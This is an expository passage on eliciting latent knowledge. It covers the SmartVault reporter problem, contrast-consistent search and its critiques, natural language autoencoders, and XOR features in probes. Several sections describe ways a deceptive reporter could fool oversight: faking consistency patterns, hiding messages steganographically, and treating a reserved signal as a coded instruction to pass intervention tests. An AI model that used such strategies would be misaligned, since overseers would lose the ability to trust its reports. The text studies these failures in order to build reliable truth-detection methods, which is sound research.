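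A human simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor. Before each answer, it spot-checks the predictor against the description and gives a nonsense answer if they differ, so it works with only one predictor. Storing the description makes the reporter more complex, but only slightly if the predictor is simple to describe. A model of physics could be simple to describe despite containing a vast number of atoms, because they all obey the same few laws.

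Two entrants proposed extending the penalty to any reporter that developers could easily convert to work with other predictors. Others wanted to penalize a reporter if its activations would help another model predict human behavior. The Alignment Research Center answered both proposals with an obfuscated human simulator, a program so scrambled that adapting it is no easier than writing a new one. Such a program would score better overall under these penalties than an unscrambled one, so training would favor it if it were easy enough to find, even though it seems unlikely to arise by chance.

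### Keeping a story straight

The penalties so far are based on one case at a time, but developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. If two plans are almost identical and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where it is visible, developers have reason to suspect that the reporter is a human simulator.

In a subtler example from Christiano and colleagues, some of the vault's plans repeatedly access a certain location in memory. The predictor's calculations account for the fact that this can corrupt the camera. They give a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know that the memory access matters, so they would put both chances at 1%.

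When the diamond looks safe, a person has two explanations that seem equally likely and needs only one. The human simulator takes the video from the predictor and the explanation from the person, so it reports each explanation about 25% of the time and rarely reports both.

| Among plans with the memory access | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | about 25% |
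| Reports that the vault stopped the thief | 1% | about 25% |
| Would report both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |
| Reports both | about 0.5% | under 1% |

The shortage of cases with both suggests that the reporter reasons with a different model from the predictor's. Developers can look for this shortage without knowing what happened in any single case.

A bad reporter could fake the missing pattern. It would start from the human simulator's answers, find pairs of facts that look suspiciously related, and adjust its answers to weaken the relation. This requires finding where people's expectations are wrong. A rough model only twice the size of the human model might reveal those mistakes, so the reporter might not need to run the huge predictor many times. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, even heavy use of the rough model takes little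 computation by comparison.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that every set of consistency checks allows some cheating strategy. If some set allowed none, the checks alone would determine the truth, but in practice we also seem to need a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. They also expected that in some possible worlds a reporter could find a cheating strategy with little computation, because the checks depend mostly on the human model and not on the size of the predictor.

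They called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some check might well give the direct translator a large computational advantage. One reason for hope is a result from the theory of computation that someone who questions two witnesses in separate rooms can verify far more than someone who questions one, because neither witness knows what the other was asked. A reporter is in a similar position if it handles each case without knowing which other cases the developers will compare it with.

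In 2021, they were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor's calculations connect the two facts. A human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for stories that people find coherent. They had no precise definition of a "reason" for consistency, so they could not yet turn the idea into a penalty.

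### Useful answers

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's activations, because the human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a hacked camera hides its theft. But a reporter can use the activations as random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers will then vary a great deal but have no connection with what happened.

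A better version rewards only useful variation. A helper model tries to use the reporter's answers for a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A true account should help it much more than random stories would.

The weakness of this proposal is steganography, the hiding of a message inside an innocent one. The reporter can pass information to the helper through its choice of words. If developers allow only yes-or-no answers, it can hide the message in its answers to questions people can't answer themselves. Twenty such answers can carry any of 2^20, or about a million, messages. Developers can require the answers to be consistent, but the reporter can still answer either way about some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. They could leave out irrelevant questions like this, but when tampering is possible, the video also doesn't show whether any took place,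 which is what they most want to know.

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that rewards descriptions in much the same way (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They trained a pair of language models. A "verbalizer" receives an activation vector (the list of activations at one point in a text) and describes it in English, and a "reconstructor" tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

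The descriptions helped researchers find why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The descriptions usually get the theme right but contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the reconstruction objective does not require descriptions to be readable, or even related in meaning to what they describe. They keep the descriptions readable by first training both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalizing large departures from that starting point.

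*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the starting point matters. The experimenters first trained one autoencoder on Claude's best guesses about what a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, would represent, and another on guesses they had told Claude to make false. They then trained both to reconstruct activations and had Claude judge whether the claims in the descriptions were true of the text.

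| Starting descriptions | Final reconstruction score | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Descriptions that are 99.3% false can get almost the same score. We would expect this from the steganography counterexample, but the experiment doesn't establish that hidden messages were responsible. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the text scored 0.67, so most of the score may come from one accurate detail. The false claims may also vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learns to read, which would be steganography in the full sense. The model was small, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of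 its claims about details judged true.

Slava Chalnev independently invented a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can identify an activation without explaining it, just as a serial number identifies a car without describing its engine. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

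There is also evidence that the descriptions bring out knowledge a model doesn't otherwise report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B various texts and asked for a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself.

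But after the early stages of training, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the techniques the model used to solve math problems without writing out the steps. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the objective by repeating the original text word for word. They made the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. That phase relies on claims that a judge can check against the text, so it again raises the question of what the verbalizer learns to say about things the judge can't check.

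### Small changes in the world

Suppose a thief raises a picture of the room in front of the camera in one second, then tries again and again, halving the time on each attempt. The picture goes up in about 4 milliseconds on the ninth attempt and about 2 on the tenth. If the camera takes a frame every 3 milliseconds, it can miss the picture's movement for the first time on the tenth attempt. The direct translator answers "stolen" every time, but the human simulator switches to "safe" on the tenth attempt, although the theft has barely changed.

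One prizewinning entry therefore required the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world lead to small changes in its answers. This resembles the proposal that projectible predicates cover convex regions, and it has the same weakness, which is that the result depends on how we measure distance. Developers can measure distances between the predictor's activations, but these may not match distances in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly but describes a very different world. The direct translator's answers then have to jump suddenly, so a human simulator may be more continuous.

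Developers also cannot easily force the predictor to use a smoother representation, because a tiny change in a ball's momentum may decide whether it clears a wall, and so where it is a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favored the direct translator.

### Compression and intervention

Another approach limits the reporter's input. A compressor model reduces the predictor's state to a short summary that is enough to answer a large set of questions but not to reconstruct the video. Without the video, it should be hard for the reporter to compute what a person would believe.

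The compressor, however, can compute what a person would believe and record only that person's answers to the chosen questions. This summary is shorter than a truthful one because it omits everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center was unsure that any compressor could do this with a realistic amount of computation, since the obvious method is to list every possible world. It concluded that the proposal makes a bad reporter's task harder, and expected the best compressor in practice to mix translation with simulation.

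Another proposal resembles Jackson's counterfactual condition for grue in considering what would follow if an answer had been different. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's "yes, the diamond is there" into "no", rerun the rest of the predictor's calculations, and ask the reporter other questions. The other answers should fit an empty pedestal if the change removed the diamond from the predictor's model of the room, but they might not if it only altered some pixels.

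A bad reporter can pass this test by reserving a small part of the predictor's state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. When someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person reasoning about that supposition. Changing the signal is easier than changing everything that represents the diamond, so the search for the smallest change changes the signal, and all the later answers sound plausible. This counterexample is logically sound but elaborate, and it doesn't show how often training would produce such a reporter.

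### Extrapolating to better evaluators

Some entrants accepted that a reporter might simulate evaluators and tried to make it simulate better ones. Developers would train it on judgments made at increasing levels of care, each labeled with its level, and then ask for judgments at a higher level than any in training. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might model how the developers produced the judgments. Such a model would be unreliable for judgments more careful than any the developers could have produced.

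*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested a similar idea in August 2026. In one experiment, a language model judged a user's answers to one-digit addition problems. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt described how easily swayed the evaluator was, from 50% to 150%. The experimenters then tested the model with a label of 0%, which it had not seen in training.

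Averaged over nine runs, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. In six runs it learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users much as it had before. The successful runs did extrapolate, but not very far, because the model had often earned more in training for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it. This was the case whenever the training label was below 100%.

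The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted responses labeled with their slant. When asked for an unbiased response, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training on the same data without labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels undid only part of the harm from the slanted data. Both experiments involved evaluators that people can easily imagine and whose verdicts they can check, but a reporter for the SmartVault would have to extrapolate to an evaluator who understands tricks that no person does.

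For a developer who needed a reporter immediately, Christiano and colleagues recommended combining many of these rules. The developer would train a variety of reporters with different penalties and data, and reject any plan if even one reporter reported tampering. A single alarm deserves attention even if every other reporter disagrees, because a reporter that does well in training and fails later is most likely to fail by giving the answer a person would give. The method stops working if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms. Some competition entrants suggested trusting the majority of reporters instead, but if training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with one another that the diamond is safe.

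## Alice's opinion: why a negation test accepts any labeling

Most proposals for a truthful reporter start from people's labels, which a reporter can match by simulating people. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method that uses no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It searches a language model's activations for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, as logic requires.

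Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a model to satisfy this law. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues proved that any set of answers can satisfy it. In some of their experiments, CCS found the opinions of a fictional character named Alice instead of the right answers.

### Contrast pairs

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and completes each one both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair. The researchers run the language model on both and record its activations at the end of each. CCS does not use labels for which text is true.

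The activations within a pair differ mainly because one text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text. They do the same for the "No" texts.

Normalization splits the texts by whether they end in "Yes" or "No" and subtracts each group's average from the activations in that group. This removes differences due to the last word and keeps differences between true and false texts. For example, suppose one activation is 5 after every "Yes" and 1 after every "No". Those are also its averages in the two groups, so it becomes 0 everywhere. Suppose another activation is 3 in true texts and 1 in false ones. If half the questions have the answer "yes", its average is 2 in both groups, so it becomes 1 in true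 texts and −1 in false ones.

A linear probe then turns the activations of each text into a probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

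| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, identifying an article's topic and choosing the right ending for a story. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. They compared CCS with the model's own answers, adjusted so that the model gave each answer equally often, and with logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe on correct labels.

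| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with correct labels | 83.7% |

The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Four points is a modest gain, and on one of the other five models CCS did slightly worse than the model's own answers. But for a method to reach this accuracy from activations alone was remarkable. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so CCS can't just have been finding peculiarities of each dataset.

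The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS can find information that doesn't reach the model's output. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the other models weren't misled, and correct answers in the same place had a similar effect.

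None of these scores can distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. The datasets contain questions that people can answer, so a probe for "what a person would say" would score about as well as a probe for the truth. Burns guessed at the time that existing models might represent only what a person would say.

### The missing bit

CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "yes". If one probe gives the two texts in a pair probabilities of 1 and 0, a probe that gives them 0 and 1 has the same loss. Negation doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, since each is the opposite of the other. Identifying the "yes" group takes one more bit of information, which has to come from outside the loss.

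Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to the test questions to choose which group to label true. They computed the accuracy with the labels each way round and reported the higher figure. That figure can't fall below 50%, and on 400 test questions random guessing would average about 52%. The advantage is small, and a few checked questions would make it unnecessary. If a probe's groups match the truth on 71.2% of questions when labeled correctly, 25 checked questions are enough to choose the right labels about 99% of the time.

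The paper also describes a way to get the bit without checked questions. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "spiders are mammals" in different groups. One of the statements must be false, so "cats are mammals and spiders are mammals" is false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false group. The researchers didn't use this method in their evaluation, and it works only if the model handles "and" correctly.

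Here the extra bit comes from knowing which word means "and". If we swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" throughout, the laws of logic stay the same, much as Goodman's definitions still hold when we swap "green" with "grue". The test with "and" also cannot distinguish the truth from the opinions of a person who reasons consistently.

### Any labeling passes

The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues takes only a few lines to prove. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains a number, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Now take a probe that outputs

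p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

Substituting these into the two terms gives

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence = (min{h, 1 − h})² = 0

Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence term is zero. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's answer to each question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. So for every feature, however irrelevant, there is a probe that has zero loss and answers each question with that feature's value.

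| Question | Truth: p⁺, p⁻ | "Contains a number": p⁺, p⁻ | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The negation test excludes most labelings. Ten questions, each with a "Yes" text and a "No" text, give twenty texts, and there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to label them true or false. Requiring opposite labels within each pair leaves 2^10, or 1,024. But those 1,024 labelings include every possible set of answers to the ten questions, because the test allows either label for a "Yes" text as long as the matching "No" text has the opposite one.

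A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probes with any outputs. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers. We construct it by replacing both probabilities with one minus themselves wherever the original probe gives a different answer from the one we want. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that also rewards outputs near 1. The original term rewards only outputs near 0, so a probe that had to give every text the same probability would have the lowest loss at 0.4 rather than 0.5.

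These theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can produce every set of answers from a given model's activations, or that training will find the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues also made a claim about the features inside a model, whereas the theorems cover all conceivable features. Someone could therefore accept both theorems and still maintain that truth is the only consistent feature salient enough for CCS to find, which only experiments could test.

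### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: Chinchilla, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. For each experiment they trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

In the first experiment, the questions were movie reviews. One text in each pair described the review's sentiment as "positive", and the other described it as "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the rest.

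In Chinchilla, CCS usually classified the reviews correctly without the extra words, but adding them reduced its accuracy to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the pairs into Banana and Shed with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct labels could still find the sentiment in the activations, but it was less salient than the last word.

The word is the same in both texts, so it can't give them opposite labels on its own. A probe needs a feature that combines the word with "positive" or "negative", such as an XOR feature, which is present when exactly one of two other features is present.

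The result varied with the model and the task. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the extra words, although some of its CCS probes also learned them. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, some Chinchilla probes classified texts by topic and others by the extra word.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on another model, Mistral-7B, and proposed a remedy. The remedy averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalizes each group separately. When the prompts contain random words, the Banana pairs and the Shed pairs tend to fall into different groups, so subtracting each group's averages removes most of the effect of the words.

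| Method, with random words added | Usual normalization | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 81% |

The second method in the table finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most, and splits the questions by their position along it. A probe trained on correct labels reached 94%. Laurito and colleagues note that their remedy doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

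Banana and Shed would also be easy to exclude with a few labels. Since the words were assigned at random, the chance that they match ten checked reviews, either way round, is 1 in 512. A rival labeling that is usually right would be much harder to exclude.

### What the loss rewards

The top principal component doesn't depend on negation, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy on the original ten datasets, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than you would expect from their accuracies alone. Both results suggest that the law of negation contributes little.

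Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by training probes on the model Llama-2-7b with only one of the two terms.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
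| Movie reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The term that encodes the law of negation does poorly alone, and removing it does little harm, because a probe can satisfy it by reading a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Every text then gets a probability near 0.5, and every pair adds up to about 1. To produce confident answers, the probe has to read a salient direction, meaning one along which the activations vary a lot. Burns and colleagues added the confidence term only to rule out the answer 0.5, but it also pushes the probe toward salient directions.

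Contrast pairs also help because the two texts in each pair are nearly identical. Once normalization has removed the effect of the last word, truth is often the most salient difference left. That salience has little to do with logic, but it can make CCS work well on ordinary questions, and CCS can fail when another difference is more salient.

### Alice's stated opinion

Because real questions rarely end with "Banana", Farquhar and colleagues next used a prompt closer to ordinary text. It introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. Her opinion, randomly chosen as "positive" or "negative", followed each review. The question "What do you think?" came next, and the text ended with either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

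The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but no longer predicted the review's sentiment well. Stating her opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the researchers had to repeat it several times for T5-FLAN-XXL.

The researchers warn in a footnote that the probes may be detecting whether the two opinion words in the text are the same. This explanation fits the results as well as the explanation that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

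| Alice's opinion | End of the text | Would Alice agree with the end? | Do the words match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | yes |
| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | no | no |
| negative | negative | yes | yes |

The last two columns show that "Alice would agree" and "the words match" give the same label to every text in the experiment, so Goodman's riddle also applies to the interpretation of the probe. The two labelings would differ on a text in which Alice says she loved or hated the film, since neither word matches "positive" or "negative".

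The prompt also leaves some doubt about the right answer. If everyone copies Alice's answers, then the speaker of "I think it is positive" presumably does too, and Alice's opinion is the correct way to complete the sentence. The experiment is still a problem for CCS, because its users can't specify which labeling they want it to find.

### Alice and the companies

In another experiment, the task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt began with three examples of Alice's answers but didn't include her opinion on the question itself. In one version, she answered all three correctly. In the other, she got the two examples about companies wrong, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who always avoided the answer "company".

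| Text | Choices | Right answer | Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a rock band's record | album, building | album | album |
| About an audio firm | company, animal | company | animal |

Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of each probe meant "true", so those texts served as the checked items. Alice is always right about them, so "the correct topic" and "the topic Alice would choose" are rival labelings that agree on every checked text but differ on every text about a company.

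On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers about companies, and the rest mostly gave the correct answers. All the probes had the same training data and did well on the other topics. Someone who could check only texts about albums and animals could not tell which kind of probe they had.

This experiment is the most like the SmartVault and has the weakest support. The methods that don't use the CCS loss mostly gave the right answers about companies. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate in both versions, and T5-11B's probes seem mainly to have learned whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect on three models and found that ordinary CCS was highly accurate. The experiment shows that CCS can learn a character's answers, but provides little evidence of how often it will.

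The wording can again be read another way. Each text ends with "Alice says" followed by one of the choices. Taken literally, that sentence is true if it correctly reports what Alice would say, so the probes that matched Alice's opinion could be the ones that classified the texts correctly.

### Professor Smith

The last experiment added no distraction. It compared three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which language models tend to repeat common misconceptions. The first prompt asked only whether an answer was true or false. The second began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The third presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

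On Chinchilla, the label-free methods did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and T5-11B stayed near chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected truth would not depend on such instructions.

Burns and colleagues had said that CCS needs a model that actually evaluates whether a text is true while processing it, not just one that can. A possible defense, then, is that the instructions may lead Chinchilla to do this when the plain prompt doesn't. Even so, someone has to choose a prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues could identify the better ones only because they had the correct answers.

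### How many features behave like truth?

Burns had foreseen part of this problem in 2022. A future model might represent what people believe as well as what is true, and CCS might find either. But Burns expected there to be few such features. When a model processes a statement, it is useful to represent whether the statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would.

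Researchers could then list the candidates by finding one feature with a low loss, then another uncorrelated with it, and so on. Choosing among eight candidates takes three bits of information, and choosing among 1,024 takes only ten.

Burns suggested separating truth from human belief with questions on which people have no opinion. On those, a feature for human belief should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for what a more knowledgeable model believes should often give a confident answer. Questions that most people get wrong could also separate the two, if somebody knows the right answers. A person watching the SmartVault's hacked camera would be confident and wrong, but developers wouldn't need to use that case. They could identify the right feature with other questions and then apply it to the vault, assuming it still tracks the truth there.

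Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Models can represent many features, and representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, along with various superstitions, helps a model predict text from the internet. A very capable model could even represent the beliefs of an imaginary expert who has confident answers where people have none, and a test based on human ignorance wouldn't exclude that expert.

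Combining directions could make the list longer still. Suppose a model represented truth along a separate direction for each of 20 subjects, such as medicine, history and law. A probe could add these directions together, with any of them reversed, and still give every statement and its negation opposite labels. There are 2^20, or about a million, such probes, and only one is right about all 20 subjects. The success of CCS probes on datasets they hadn't trained on is evidence against truth being split up this way, at least for the simple tasks in those datasets.

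The number of candidates may matter less than either side suggests. If each checked question eliminated half of them, 20 questions would be enough to pick one out of a million. But no number of checked questions can separate two candidates that agree on all of them. Burns's search would also have trouble listing the most important rival, a feature for what people believe. People are right about most questions, so this feature is strongly correlated with truth, and a search for uncorrelated features would miss it.

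Direct evidence on the number of features is scarce. The team that ran the Alice experiments also looked for probes that tracked the mistaken beliefs of political groups, but found mostly inconsistent and inaccurate ones. Schouten and Bloem offer a better way to list the features. They rewrite the search so that it returns a set of directions, each scored by how consistently it separates the two texts in a pair, relative to how much the activations vary along it. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, no single direction stood out. Their method can reveal that several features are competing, but somebody still has to work out what each represents.

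Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods with stricter consistency tests to avoid distractions like Banana but still fail to distinguish truth from the beliefs of simulated characters. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found that they were not reliable either. In a 2024 talk, Farquhar's co-author Vikrant Varma raised the possibility of studying a model's internal workings for differences between how it represents truth and other things. Alice's opinions can be as consistent as the truth, but a model might have to compute them differently, for instance by first working out what is true and then adjusting for her dislike of companies.

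## True and negated statements: rival directions inside a language model

The word "not" lets researchers define a rival to truth and study it using statements whose labels they know. Here, a statement is negated if it contains "not" and affirmative if it doesn't. The rival label, "true XOR negated", applies to statements that are true or negated but not both.

| Statement | True | Negated | True XOR negated |
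|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |

The labels "true" and "true XOR negated" agree on every affirmative statement and disagree on every negated one. "True XOR negated" has the same form as Goodman's definition of grue, since it applies to affirmative statements if they are true and to negated statements if they are false. Someone who has checked only affirmative statements is in the same position as someone who has examined emeralds only before time t.

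Unlike grue, this rival has an ordinary meaning. It applies to both the affirmative and negated statements about Paris and France, and to neither statement about Paris and Japan, so here it means that the city and the country belong together. That information is useful for predicting text. The rival is also easier to detect than grue, because one negated statement with a known label is enough to distinguish it from truth.

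### Four points on a square

A linear probe can output "true XOR negated" only if the model's activations make that labeling available. Let a and b be any two features, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Their four combinations are the corners of a square: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A linear probe divides the square with a straight line. A line that separates (1,1) from the other corners gives "a and b", and one that separates (0,0) from the others gives "a or b".

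No line separates the corners (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1). If one did, the probe's total w₁a + w₂b + c would be positive at (1,0) and (0,1), so the sum of those two totals, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, would be positive. But the totals at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum, so they can't both be negative.

Adding a third coordinate for XOR turns the corners into (0,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0). This raises two opposite corners above the square, so a plane can separate them from the other two. A model can also make this separation possible by storing "a and b" along a separate direction, without computing XOR for its own sake, because a XOR b = a + b − 2 × (a AND b).

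The Banana and Shed experiment by Farquhar and colleagues required a feature like this, combining the extra word with "positive" or "negative". Rohin Shah, a co-author, thought that models often represent XORs of features. Sam Marks, who studies the internals of language models, found this very implausible and ran experiments in 2024 to prove Shah wrong.

Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of a set of affirmative and negated statements about the locations of cities, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-2-13B at the period that ended each statement. A probe for "starts with Alice XOR contains 'not'" was almost perfectly accurate on new statements, even though computing this XOR has no obvious use for the model. Probes for all the other XORs Marks tried were also almost perfectly accurate. Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

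The finding may not extend to every model. When another researcher tried to reproduce it on a different model, using the speaker's name and the sentiment of product reviews as the two features, the XOR probe reached at most 75% accuracy. A probe that computes "a or b" would also reach 75%, because it matches XOR on three of the four combinations of a and b.

### What a probe learns when a feature never varies

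XOR features are a problem for anyone who trains a probe for a feature a on data where another feature, b, is always absent. In such data, a and "a XOR b" match on every item, so the probe could learn either one, but they are opposites wherever b is present.

Let each feature be +1 when present and −1 when absent. Suppose the model stores a along one direction with size s, and the XOR along another direction, at right angles to it, with size 1. A simple way to train a probe is to subtract the average activations of the items without a from those of the items with a. This gives the two directions weights of s and 1. An item with a gets a total of s² + 1 if b is absent and s² − 1 if b is present, because the XOR changes sign.

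| Size of a relative to the XOR | Total for an item with a, b absent | Total for an item with a, b present | Labels where b is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | all reversed |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | no better than chance |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | all correct |

Probes trained on one kind of text often work on another. Marks had to explain this, because if the two features were always equally salient, a probe's accuracy would fall to chance as soon as any feature that had been constant in training changed.

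The problem would be solved if the basic feature were more salient than the XOR, and Marks's data showed signs of this. The speaker's name and the word "not" appeared along the first and third principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth component on. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on affirmative statements worked less well on negated ones.

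Shah thought this had a fairly natural explanation. If an XOR is a by-product of other computations, we would expect it to be weaker than the features it combines, and XORs of three or more features to be weaker still. If the model computes an XOR because it is useful, but only rarely, it will use little of its capacity on it. A more useful XOR could be as salient as a basic feature, and Shah pointed out that a model may have to combine a feature with "not" in this way to capture the word's effect.

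They also disagreed about whether the problem was new. Shah saw it as another case of a probe picking up a feature that happens to match the intended one in training. Marks replied that developers can vary a few suspicious features in their data, but not every combination of features. Twenty features have about a million combinations. But a theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that linear probes can read every XOR combination of N features only if the model's list of activations has at least 2^(N/2) entries. Llama-2-13B's lists have 5,120 entries, too few for all the combinations of 25 features.

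*Compressed Computation* (2025) supports Shah's view with a toy network. A probe can read both a basic feature and an XOR from the network's neurons, but it needs larger weights for the XOR. The squared weights on the network's four groups of neurons add up to about 267 for the XOR and 46 for the basic feature. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it would favor the basic feature. But as with description length, this preference depends on how the network happens to arrange its features.

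### How probes handle "not"

In real models, "true XOR negated" can be more salient than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Few of these statements contained a negation. The probes then correctly labeled 81% to 83% of a set of scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

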